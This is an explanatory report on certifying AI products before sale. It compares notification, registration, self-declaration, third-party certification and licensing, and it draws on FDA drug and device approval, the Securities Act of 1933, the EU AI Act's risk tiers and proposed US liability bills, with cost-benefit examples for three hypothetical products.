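# Certifying AI systems before sale: harm categories, registration statements and public disclosure

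## What it means to certify an AI product before sale

Under pre-market certification, a firm may sell a product only after the product has passed a stated check and someone has recorded the result. Airliners, prescription drugs and gas boilers are sold this way. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the rule would require a firm to place its product in a harm category (a class based on the damage the product could do), file a document on its tests and expected harms, and pass whatever check that category requires. No single law contains the whole scheme. Legislators and scholars have assembled it from older regimes, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

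### Model, system, provider, sale

For legal purposes, a chat assistant has two layers, an AI model and the AI system built around it. The model is the trained program, made up of an architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and parameters (the numbers set by training). The system is the model together with its interface, instructions, safeguards and tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly this distinction, based on a screening of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found about twice as many definitions of "system" as of "model". The European Union's 2024 AI Act has the same imbalance. Its list of definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) includes AI systems and general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products, but not "AI model" on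 its own.

Responsibility for a harm can depend on where the line is drawn between a model and the system built around it. According to Sun and colleagues, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material because the parts they had added around the model had elicited that material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the handling of personal data in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model.

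The provider is the firm that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A hospital that buys and uses the system is a deployer. "Sale" here means what the Act calls "placing on the market", the first supply of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be paid or free, so a free chatbot counts. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains the model.

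A rule tied to sale can miss what a firm does with its own product before anyone outside has it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and that the models a firm keeps to itself are often its most capable. The argument that the Act covers internal use is fairly direct for AI systems, because the Act also applies to "putting into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the text mentions only placing on the market. However, one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs without the force of an article) treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Two exemptions may exclude some internal use. One is for systems and models made and used solely for scientific research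 and development, and the other is for research, testing and development before sale or first use. Pistillo reads both narrowly and thinks most internal use falls inside the Act, but calls the question open. In guidelines that do not bind the courts, the European Commission accepts that some internal use of models counts, where it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU.

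Other drafters have written rules that apply before a model is sold. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes certifying such models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, would require developers to obtain a first authorisation before they begin training.

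### Five instruments

Governments have several ways to impose a check before a sale, and they can combine them. NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, a 2023 guide by a working group of the US National AI Advisory Committee, lists registration, licensing, premarket approval, disclosure and audits among others. Five instruments matter here, and they can be ranked by how much a public authority can do before the first customer has the product.

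Notification is the lightest requirement. The firm tells the authority that the product exists and can then sell it without waiting for permission. In the EU, for example, the company responsible for a new face cream must enter the product's details in an online portal before sale. The authority learns what is on the market and whom to contact, and a poison centre can look the product up when a child swallows some. Notification doesn't give the authority power to block the sale, so inspectors who want the cream off the shelves have to use other powers and show that something is wrong with it. The AI Act also has a notification duty, which requires a provider whose model passes a set amount of training computation to notify the Commission within two weeks.

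A registration system requires firms to have an entry in an official register to trade. American makers of medical devices, for example, register their premises and list their products with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can take action against a firm that sells without an entry, and does not have to prove that the product hurt anyone. But an entry is not a judgment of the device, and under FDA rules it is misleading for a firm to advertise its registration as official approval.

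With a self-declaration, the firm tests its own product against a published requirement and signs a statement that the product meets it. The NAIAC guide gives the example of software makers attesting to their own compliance with a security standard. Before sale, the authority usually sees little besides the signed statement. Afterwards, it can demand the supporting evidence, order the product off the market and punish false statements, but these powers are useful only if it has the staff to investigate.

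Under third-party certification, an outside specialist judges the product. Nobody may sell a new type of gas boiler in the EU, for example, until a notified body has examined the design and issued a certificate. Notified bodies are organisations that EU countries designate for this purpose. The state supervises them and can remove their designation, but it does not normally examine the boiler itself. The EU calls the process of showing that a product meets the legal requirements "conformity assessment". Depending on the product, this can mean a self-declaration or a notified body's certificate.

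Approval and licensing are the strictest instruments because the firm cannot proceed until the authority agrees. Approval applies to a product, while a licence applies to a person or firm. Since 2008, American law has allowed only licence holders to arrange mortgages. The authority can refuse, attach conditions, and later suspend or revoke its permission. NAIAC points out that a licence is compulsory whereas a certificate may be optional. As used here, "certification" is always compulsory, whichever of the five instruments is used.

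The ranking measures the authority's power, which may not match the burden on the firm. A share offering in the United States needs only a registration, yet the prospectus, the main part of that filing, now averages 184 pages, according to Keltner (2024) in *Supporting Retail Investors with AI Enhanced Disclosure*. The AI scheme derives mainly from this kind of filing and from drug approval.

### Drug approval, 1937 to 1962

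In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company, found a way to turn sulfanilamide, a common treatment for throat infections, into a liquid. The company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates across the country, mainly for children. According to *Certified Safe*, nobody tested the liquid for toxicity until a month later, when doctors in Oklahoma had reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory examined it. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the bottles, but more than 100 people died. No rule required Massengill to test the drug for safety. The FDA's legal ground for seizing the stock was that the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none.

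The deaths led Congress to pass a drug safety law it had favoured for some time. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a maker to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The drug could then go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. This first American system of drug control before sale fell short of approval as people now understand it, and it did not require the maker to show that the drug worked.

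Thalidomide led the United States to change how it approves new drugs. The drug caused birth defects, mostly abroad; the United States had 17 cases. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 gave the agency 180 days for review and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. Under the amendments, a new drug needs the agency's approval before sale, whereas previously it could be sold if the agency did not object in time.

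Under this arrangement, the regulator's power comes almost entirely from controlling entry to the market. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes this to the rule that a company cannot market a drug to physicians without approval. Once the drug is in commercial use, the FDA's ability to act drops significantly, though doctors and insurers can still decline to prescribe it or pay for it. The institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, saw no comparable requirement for AI companies at the time, and took no position on whether the United States should create a new agency to impose one.

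### The registration statement, from 1933

The Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929, relies instead on disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Regulation S-K lists what the statement must include, such as a summary, a description of the business and management's discussion of the finances, and a companion regulation covers the accounts. Anyone can read the filings in EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

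Under section 8 of the Act, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, and only then may the company complete a sale. In practice, companies usually add a clause that delays the effective date. SEC staff then send comments, the company amends the document, and the staff declare it effective on a day that suits both. If a statement contains a material falsehood or omits something material, the SEC can issue a stop order, which suspends the statement and the company's right to sell.

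The SEC may not refuse an offering because the shares are a bad buy. A company with a terrible business can sell shares if it describes the business accurately. Keltner explains that investors make their own decisions under this system and that the government makes no claim that an offering is fair. Sam Rayburn, who backed the law and later became Speaker of the House, wanted the buyer to have all the pertinent information, "and then let him beware". The Act makes it unlawful to tell a buyer that the SEC has approved the investment.

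The registration statement has force because Section 11 lets buyers of the shares sue over a material untruth or omission in it. The company is liable almost regardless of fault. Its directors, the banks that underwrote the offering and the accountants who certified the figures can avoid liability if they show that they investigated with reasonable care, so each has a personal motive to read the statement before it is filed. The drawback is that companies pad their statements to protect themselves against lawsuits, and Keltner describes long risk sections that dwell on dangers with little bearing on the business.

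In 1938 the FDA and SEC regimes were more alike than they are today. In both, a filing took effect after a set period unless the agency objected. The FDA could object that the drug was dangerous, while the SEC could object only that the document was false or incomplete.

### The composite scheme and three test products

To certify an AI product, the provider first places it in a harm category, which determines the checks it must pass. The provider then files a registration statement that describes the product, how it learns, its safety test results, and the expected harms, with the likelihood (per use or per year) and severity of each. The provider, an outside body or a public authority, depending on the category, then checks the statement, the product or both. The authority publishes the statement, except for anything the law lets the provider withhold, and the product may go on sale.

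The parts of this scheme come from different areas of regulation. Harm categories come from medical device regulation and from the EU AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The registration statement and its publication follow the Securities Act of 1933, and the power to refuse a dangerous product follows drug law. China has its own filing rules for AI services. In the United States, the legal scholar Andrew Tutt argued for "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate hearing in 2023 an agency that would license the most capable models. Opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes alongside these supporters, expect such a regime to cause technological stagnation.

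The four steps don't determine whether the check works like the FDA's or the SEC's. Two laws could require identical forms, but under an FDA-style law the authority would ask whether the product is safe enough to sell, while under an SEC-style law it would ask whether the form is true. Legislators have to choose, and they can choose differently for different categories. The consequences are easier to see with three imaginary products.

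The first is a spam filter that a small company sells to offices. Its model sorts incoming mail into inbox and junk and keeps adjusting as users correct its mistakes. It can send a job offer to junk or let a fraudulent invoice through. The European Commission lists spam filters among the applications for which the AI Act has no rules, and *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, groups them with video games and product suggestions. Requiring a long statement for this product would be hard to defend.

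The second is a chatbot that takes patients' symptoms and advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The Council of the EU puts ordinary chatbots in its "limited risk" level, but a product that steers medical decisions may also come under medical device law, which has its own classes. Suppose that in tests the chatbot tells one heart-attack patient in 200 to stay at home, and its provider reports this honestly. Under a rule modelled on the Securities Act, the statement takes effect because it is complete, and clinics decide whether to buy. Unlike the investors of 1933, though, they are choosing on behalf of someone else. Under a rule modelled on drug approval, the authority weighs the missed heart attacks against what patients would do without the chatbot, and may refuse to approve it.

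The third is a general-purpose model that its provider sells through an interface, which lets other firms' software send it text and get text back. Customers use it to draft contracts or write computer code, and the provider cannot list every use in advance. The patient chatbot runs on this model. If the chatbot tells a man with chest pain to go back to bed, the cause may be the instructions that the chatbot firm wrote or the model it bought, and the two firms would have filed separate statements, perhaps in different categories.

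## Why check before sale rather than after harm

In most markets, courts and regulators step in after a product has hurt someone, and the prospect of paying for harm makes sellers careful. Anyone who wants AI products checked before sale has to explain why that isn't enough. The usual argument has four premises: the provider knows more than the buyer, some harms can't be repaired or compensated, lawsuits come too late or fail, and an examiner can tell safe products from unsafe ones. The argument needs all four. If examiners can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, for example, a review delays good products and certifies bad ones.

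The best-known argument for checking algorithms before sale is Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, proposed a federal agency that would keep certain classes of algorithm off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use and had taken adequate steps against misuse. He would leave most software alone, since a program that predicts which soap a customer will buy does little damage when it is wrong.

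Tutt argues mainly from history. Congress strengthened the FDA after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, and he would rather have an agency for software before a disaster happens. This history explains how drug approval came about, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits of approval would outweigh its burdens for software.

### What the provider knows

A clinic that buys the patient chatbot sees a demonstration and a price, while the provider has seen the training data, the test results and the versions it abandoned. Tutt argues that people can judge the benefits and dangers of most goods themselves, but that it takes an expert to quantify those of a complex algorithm. Regulators aren't much better informed than the clinic. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who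 warned publicly in 2023 about biosecurity risks from advanced models, although the internal studies behind the warning remained unpublished.

One objection is that the provider may not understand its system either. In 2011 IBM's Watson, a computer playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. According to Tutt, its engineers had several explanations and did not really know which was right. Requiring providers to disclose only what they already know would reveal very little in such a case. But the provider can usually find out more easily than anyone else, because it has the system, the data and the staff. A rule that makes sale depend on evidence gives the provider a reason to investigate. Massengill could have tested its solvent in 1937, but no rule required it to.

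Supporters of pre-sale checks want firms to bear the burden of proof. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration argued that firms should have to prove that their systems work as claimed. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed a licensing scheme based on the same idea in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under their scheme, a firm would have to show, before anyone used its system, that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, suited to its purpose and open to correction.

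The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for a new product. Under ordinary law, a doubtful product stays on sale until someone proves it harmful, while under licensing it stays off the market until the firm proves it acceptable. NTIA did not go as far as recommending a general rule. It thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system, and it reported smaller firms' fear that licensing would protect established ones.

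Disclosure may not be enough to protect people, even when the problem is that buyers lack information. The Securities Act gives investors information and lets them choose for themselves, but a clinic that reads about the patient chatbot is choosing for its patients. Even a reader who bears the risk may not benefit. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice, and their clients found it harder to refuse.

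### Harms that money does not repair

Damages can pay to replace a wrecked car, but they can't bring back a child killed by Massengill's medicine. Tutt expects dangers this serious from some learning systems, such as those that drive cars, assist surgeons or keep a power grid running.

Courts award damages for deaths partly to make other firms careful. A firm that expects to pay the full cost of a death has reason to prevent it, whether or not money consoles the family, but a firm can pay only what it has. A company with $50m in assets would lose everything in either a $50m disaster or a $2bn one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

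Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the patient chatbot gets people to hospital sooner, some patients will die while the provider waits for its certificate. Nobody will know who they were, and nobody will sue. Either approach can therefore allow irreversible harm, so the choice between them depends on how much each would allow.

Unlike medicine, software can also often be corrected after sale. FDA inspectors had to track down Massengill's bottles across the country, whereas the provider of an online chatbot can change it for every customer within hours. A commenter cited by NTIA fears that licensing would slow such corrections. Providers lose this advantage when they let people download the model, because they can't recall the copies. The argument for checking before sale barely applies to the spam filter, because a misfiled job offer usually stays in the junk folder, where the user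 can still find it.

### Why lawsuits may fail

Tutt gives three reasons why ordinary lawsuits will handle algorithms poorly. First, courts have a workable standard of carelessness for people but not for programs. If a self-driving car causes a collision to avoid a worse one, it may be unclear whether that was a fault or good driving. Second, causes are hard to trace. If hiring software rejects too many applicants from one group, the reason might be a programming error, the training data, discrimination in society at large, or chance. Third, responsibility is spread across firms when one sells the data, another sells the model, and a third sells a service in which a person approves each decision.

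Other writers share his pessimism. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, finds very few legal remedies for people hurt by unsafe AI products. Guha and colleagues explain that when a job applicant alleges that software discriminates and the employer gives a legitimate reason for using it, the applicant must show that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. This is very difficult without the firm's data and computing power. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, sees this strain on liability law as one reason lawmakers in the United States and the EU have turned to regulating risk in advance.

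If the chatbot tells a man with chest pain to go back to bed and he dies, his widow must show that the advice was defective and that he would have lived if he had gone to hospital. The provider can answer that nurses on telephone lines also tell some heart-attack patients to stay home. The provider's test results show an error rate of one in 200, which no one could infer from a single death.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, thinks critics give up on the courts too soon. Product liability, the law on harm from defective goods, has already adapted to cars, mass production and online marketplaces because judges asked who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. She argues that lawsuits are most useful when nobody yet knows what the rules should be. Injured people come forward, evidence comes out and courts try different remedies. Regulators can later turn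 the best remedies into rules.

Her historical example is fracking, the extraction of gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. Its dangers to groundwater were so uncertain at first that, in her view, regulators could hardly have written good rules in advance. She cites a fellow scholar's observation that Europe kept fracking out because of its worries, while the United States went ahead and many of the feared harms never appeared. Fracking is a favourable example, though. Thalidomide was also a new product with unknown dangers, and thousands of children around the world were born with severe disabilities because of it.

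Some evidence suggests that technology firms take product liability seriously. When Google defended its video recommendations before the US Supreme Court in 2023, its lawyer said that product liability claims worried her more than defamation claims. Sharkey cites a count of 186 federal complaints against major social media platforms since 2016, 179 of them filed in the year before March 2023. A federal court in California let some of these claims proceed, including claims over missing parental controls. Complaints are much easier to file than to win, but sellers can't dismiss the risk.

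### Product liability as the rival instrument

If the problem is that liability law fits AI badly, legislators can change the law instead of adding an examiner. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue in federal court over harm from AI systems. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable, however careful it had been, if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

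Several provisions deal with the problems Tutt described. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the firm that deployed the system may have to pay in its place. A court could also infer a defect when the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, so the victim wouldn't have to find the exact fault in the model. That inference wouldn't help the widow much, because patients also receive bad advice from competent nurses. She would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

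The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a 2026 model bill for state legislatures from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, covers only models that can work across several domains and could cause death or comparable harm without meaningful human control. A developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model had acted on its own. Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full damages from any one of them. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer.

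Under this bill, no examiner would review a model before sale, but a court deciding whether the model was defective would have to consider how rigorous and independent the developer's testing had been before release, and whether the developer had retested after major changes. A prudent developer would therefore build much the same file as under certification, but nobody outside would have to read it until someone got hurt.

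Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a compromise between checking before sale and liability after harm. A new agency would certify AI systems, but certification would be voluntary and the agency couldn't ban uncertified ones. Firms that sold certified systems would face limited liability, roughly for negligence, while firms that sold uncertified systems would face strict liability, joint and several.

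Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing $2bn of harm. Without a certificate, the provider's expected liability is $100m. If certification costs $30m in fees and lost time and removes most of that liability, the provider will apply. But a firm with only $50m in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $2.5m and it will skip the certificate. On its own, Scherer's bargain therefore gives the least incentive to the firms that lawsuits deter least. Strict liability for sellers and distributors would help, because a wealthy distributor might refuse to handle uncertified products.

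Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the Future of Life Institute's bill makes compliance a complete defence. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that broke a safety rule would count as defective for the risks the rule covers, but a court could still find a compliant product defective. If a certificate protects the firm, the victims of a wrongly certified product bear part of the loss. Without that protection, the firm pays for both the review and the lawsuits. American medical law has both arrangements. Makers of devices with full FDA approval have been largely immune from state-law claims over safety since 2008, while makers of brand-name drugs can still face claims over their warnings.

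### Whether an examiner can tell

Tutt's agency would set a measurable standard for each use. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American traffic in 2012. Software that screens job applicants couldn't under-represent any protected group by more than 20%. The agency could also approve a product for limited use, such as driving on highways only.

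These standards are clear, but proving that a product meets them can be very hard. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would have to drive about 265 million miles before its maker could be 95% confident that it meets the standard, far more than a firm can manage before its first sale. The examiner would have to accept other evidence, such as simulations or rates of minor crashes, and trust that it predicts deaths.

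General-purpose models are harder still to check before sale. Guha and colleagues point out that crash tests are useful because engineers know how cars crash, whereas the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the jobs customers will give it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell found that drug-style approval fits the most advanced models badly in several ways. The regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, harm may spread beyond the user, and many firms share the work of building and supplying a model. They did not rule approval out, but thought regulators would first need to learn from other rules and from better tests.

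Gailmard and colleagues add that many dangers, including security holes and misuse, may become apparent only once people use a system. They recommend that firms report serious incidents to the government, as drug and aviation companies do, and that the government accept voluntary reports of milder ones. This would teach regulators about harms that testing had missed, but only after someone had suffered or nearly suffered them.

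If an examiner can't tell good products from bad, the certificates may themselves do harm. The AI Now Institute, in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, fears "check-box certification" that distracts from the enforcement powers governments already have. An examiner is much more likely to be able to judge the patient chatbot. The examiner can give it thousands of written cases with known diagnoses and compare its advice with nurses' advice. The cases won't capture every way a frightened person describes chest pain, but they would reveal a chatbot that often sends heart-attack patients home.

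### Do all the instruments fail?

Guha and colleagues consider whether the common proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) are technically possible and whether a government could run them. They find serious problems with each.

Disclosure depends on honest and complete reports, yet US Customs and Border Protection left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its public inventory. Registration requires someone to decide which models are dangerous. Rules that judge danger by the amount of training computation will miss small models as these improve, and a broad rule could overwhelm the agency, since Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 120,000 in 2023. Filing duties also need enforcement. In a sample of clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to a federal database, almost 55% broke the reporting rules.

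Licensing raises the question of when an updated model needs a new licence, and its costs favour large firms. Audits can provide little real scrutiny. HireVue, which sells hiring software, limited the scope of a civil-rights audit, then publicised it and let outsiders read it only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

There is good evidence that licensing, registration and audits have a poor record, but it counts against some uses more than others. The technical objections to licensing are strongest for models without a set purpose. Licensing already exists for products with one job, and Guha and colleagues note that the FDA had allowed more than 500 AI-enabled medical devices onto the market by October 2022. The fear that registrations would overwhelm an agency is a reason to register fewer products. Guha and colleagues also cite research in which registration reduced misreporting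 by hedge funds and inspections by the American audit regulator improved auditors' work. However, the regulator still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022.

Liability has these problems too, because a judge who must decide whether a model's design was reasonable needs the same missing standards as an examiner and will have less time to develop them. Rather than leave everything to the courts, Guha and colleagues favour incident reports, oversight of outside auditors, and the use of existing agencies instead of a new one with wide powers. They would also ask whether a rule on AI is the right tool at all. For biological weapons, they suggest policing the laboratories that could make a pathogen. In 2023 they argued that chatbots offered little beyond what Wikipedia did, but that comparison would need repeating with current models.

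Gailmard and colleagues' doubts about government capacity are harder to answer. They report that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10m for 2024, while Anthropic alone received a $4bn investment from Amazon. An agency with so little money might have to rely on the firms' own tests, and it would be slow to check systems.

### What a delay costs

Checking before sale is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of review plus the benefit lost to delay. The expected harm prevented is the chance of serious harm, times the share of dangerous products that the check catches, times the size of the harm. The benefit lost is the length of the delay in years times the product's yearly benefit.

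If a product has a 5% chance of causing $2bn of net harm, a check before sale that catches 60% of dangerous products prevents an expected $60m of harm (0.05 × 0.6 × $2bn). If the check costs $5m and takes three months, and the product would bring benefits of $100m a year, the delay costs $25m. The total cost is then $30m, so the check is worthwhile. If the net harm would be $200m instead, the check prevents only an expected $6m of harm and still costs $30m.

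The answer also depends on the other figures. The median FDA review of a standard drug took about ten months in 2018, and a delay of that length would raise the cost to $88m. The chance of harm should be the chance that remains when firms already fear lawsuits. If better liability law cut that chance from 5% to 2.5%, the $30m review would prevent $30m of harm and only break even.

So far the calculation has counted only the dangerous products that the examiner misses, but the examiner will also refuse some safe ones. Suppose that it wrongly refuses 10% of safe products and that each refusal costs five years of benefits, or $500m. Since 95% of products are safe, this adds $47.5m (0.95 × 0.1 × $500m) to the expected cost per product.

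| Case | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn harm, three-month delay | $60m | $30m | Yes |
| $200m harm, three-month delay | $6m | $30m | No |
| $2bn harm, ten-month delay | $60m | $88m | No |
| $2bn harm, liability halves the chance | $30m | $30m | Breaks even |
| $2bn harm, 10% of safe products refused | $60m | $77.5m | No |

In the last case, the check would be worthwhile only if the examiner wrongly refused fewer than about 6% of safe products. Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because the people who would have benefited from a refused product rarely know it existed, while the victims of a bad product can complain to the examiner.

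The $200m product could still justify a lighter check, in which the provider runs a set list of tests and signs a declaration. If this check cost $500,000, caused no delay and caught only 20% of dangerous products, it would prevent $2m of expected harm from the $200m product, four times its cost. For the $2bn product it would prevent $20m, a net gain of $19.5m, but the full review would do better, with a net gain of $30m before counting wrongful refusals.

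On these figures, with a 5% chance of harm, neither check is worth its cost if the harm would be below $50m. The declaration is the better choice between $50m and about $1.5bn, and the full review is better above that. If the examiner wrongly refuses 5% of safe products, the upper boundary rises to about $2.7bn. A single rule for all products would therefore either burden the harmless ones or barely check the dangerous ones, which is the economic argument for tiers. The spam filter would almost certainly fall in the lowest band. The patient chatbot's band would depend on how many patients use it and how often it is wrong, and the general-purpose model has no single harm figure to put into the formula.

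## Sorting products by the harm they could do

Tiers work only if someone can tell a product that could do $50m of harm from one that could do $2bn before anyone has run the tests that the tier is supposed to trigger. Harm categories therefore have to be based on something that tends to go with harm and that a regulator can see early, rather than on measured harm. Examples are the job the product does, the older product it resembles, and the provider's answers to a questionnaire. Each of these puts some products in the wrong category, so much depends on who does the sorting and on what happens to products that nobody had in mind when the rule was written.

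### Listed uses in the European Union

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. The top group consists of practices that Article 5 bans outright, whatever a system's test results. One example is scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly for it in unrelated matters. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus, adds bans from 2 December 2026 on systems that produce realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans if it intends its system to produce such material, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get it without major technical changes and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Two image generators with the same purpose can therefore fall in different groups because one has better filters.

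High-risk systems, the next category, may go on sale only after a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rule, lists two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through the product laws listed in Annex I, which cover toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices and other products. The system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an outside body to assess it. A safety component is one meant to prevent injury or damage, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples from household heating. Software that adjusts the flame in a gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component if its failure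 could cause a carbon monoxide leak or a fire. Software that learns a family's habits and sets the heating to match is not, because the worst outcome is a cold home or a high bill. In July 2026 legislators added much the same distinction to the Act.

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency care, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the uses named within each area count. Filtering job applications is one of them. If the company behind the spam filter started selling it to recruiters and advertised that it also sets weak applications aside, the product would be on the list, even if the program hardly changed.

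Other systems are subject only to transparency duties, which can also apply to high-risk systems. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and generators of images, sound or text must mark their output in a form that software can detect. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that generators already on the market by then have until 2 December to add the marking. All remaining systems, including ordinary spam filters, have no category-specific duties.

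The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Those for Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I a year later, but the Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Most products already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a provider with a nearly finished product has a reason to launch before they begin.

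### The exemption a provider grants itself

An Annex III use doesn't always make a system high-risk. Under Article 6(3), the provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because its job is limited in one of four ways:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting job applications into a common format.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
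- It looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, for example a teacher who marked one class more harshly than the rest, without replacing the human judgment.
- It prepares material for someone else's assessment, for instance by translating documents.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automatically evaluating people on things like their work, health or reliability. The Commission's draft is also strict about preparatory work, the last item on the list. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reads the draft as excluding any system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation.

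A provider can claim the exemption without anyone's approval. It must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the reasoning to a national authority on request. Statewatch's *Annex II*, which reproduces an earlier wording, requires the database entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the system is on sale. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, no longer requires either, but the entry must still state the condition the provider relies on.

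Legislators wanted to make registration cheaper for systems that by definition pose little risk. The authority can still get the provider's full reasoning, but others cannot. A trade union that looks up a hiring tool, for example, will see that the provider considers its work a narrow procedural task, but will have no way to tell whether that is plausible.

### Resemblance to an older device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only follow general rules on manufacture and labelling, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet rules written for their type, and the maker usually has to file a notification called a 510(k) before sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk. They need premarket approval,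 for which the maker has to show, normally with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

In a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the evidence must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. The FDA therefore compares the two products instead of estimating the new device's harm from scratch.

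Under the American scheme, a new kind of device with nothing to compare it with starts in Class III automatically. Its maker can ask the FDA to move it down through a procedure called De Novo, and if the agency agrees, later devices can use it for their own comparisons. In the EU, an AI system that no list mentions starts at the bottom, with no duties, and stays there unless legislators notice it and move it up.

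About 96% of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list took the comparison route, the 510(k). *CDRH New*, the FDA's update log, shows a new version of the list on 4 September 2026. The list now has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

The mix of products explains a good part of that share. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology at 76% of the list. A program that flags possible bleeding on a brain scan does much the same job as the previous program, and the agency can compare their error rates. But comparison gets weaker as it is repeated, because if each device only has to match the one before it, the latest may be many steps from any device that went through a full trial. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded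 that the 510(k) process was not a reliable screen for the safety and effectiveness of moderate-risk devices.

The Medical Futurist also reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, the technology behind most chatbots. The agency is still working out how to sort these devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes the agency's paper, open for comment until 19 October, which outlines a possible framework that would rate risk on two axes.

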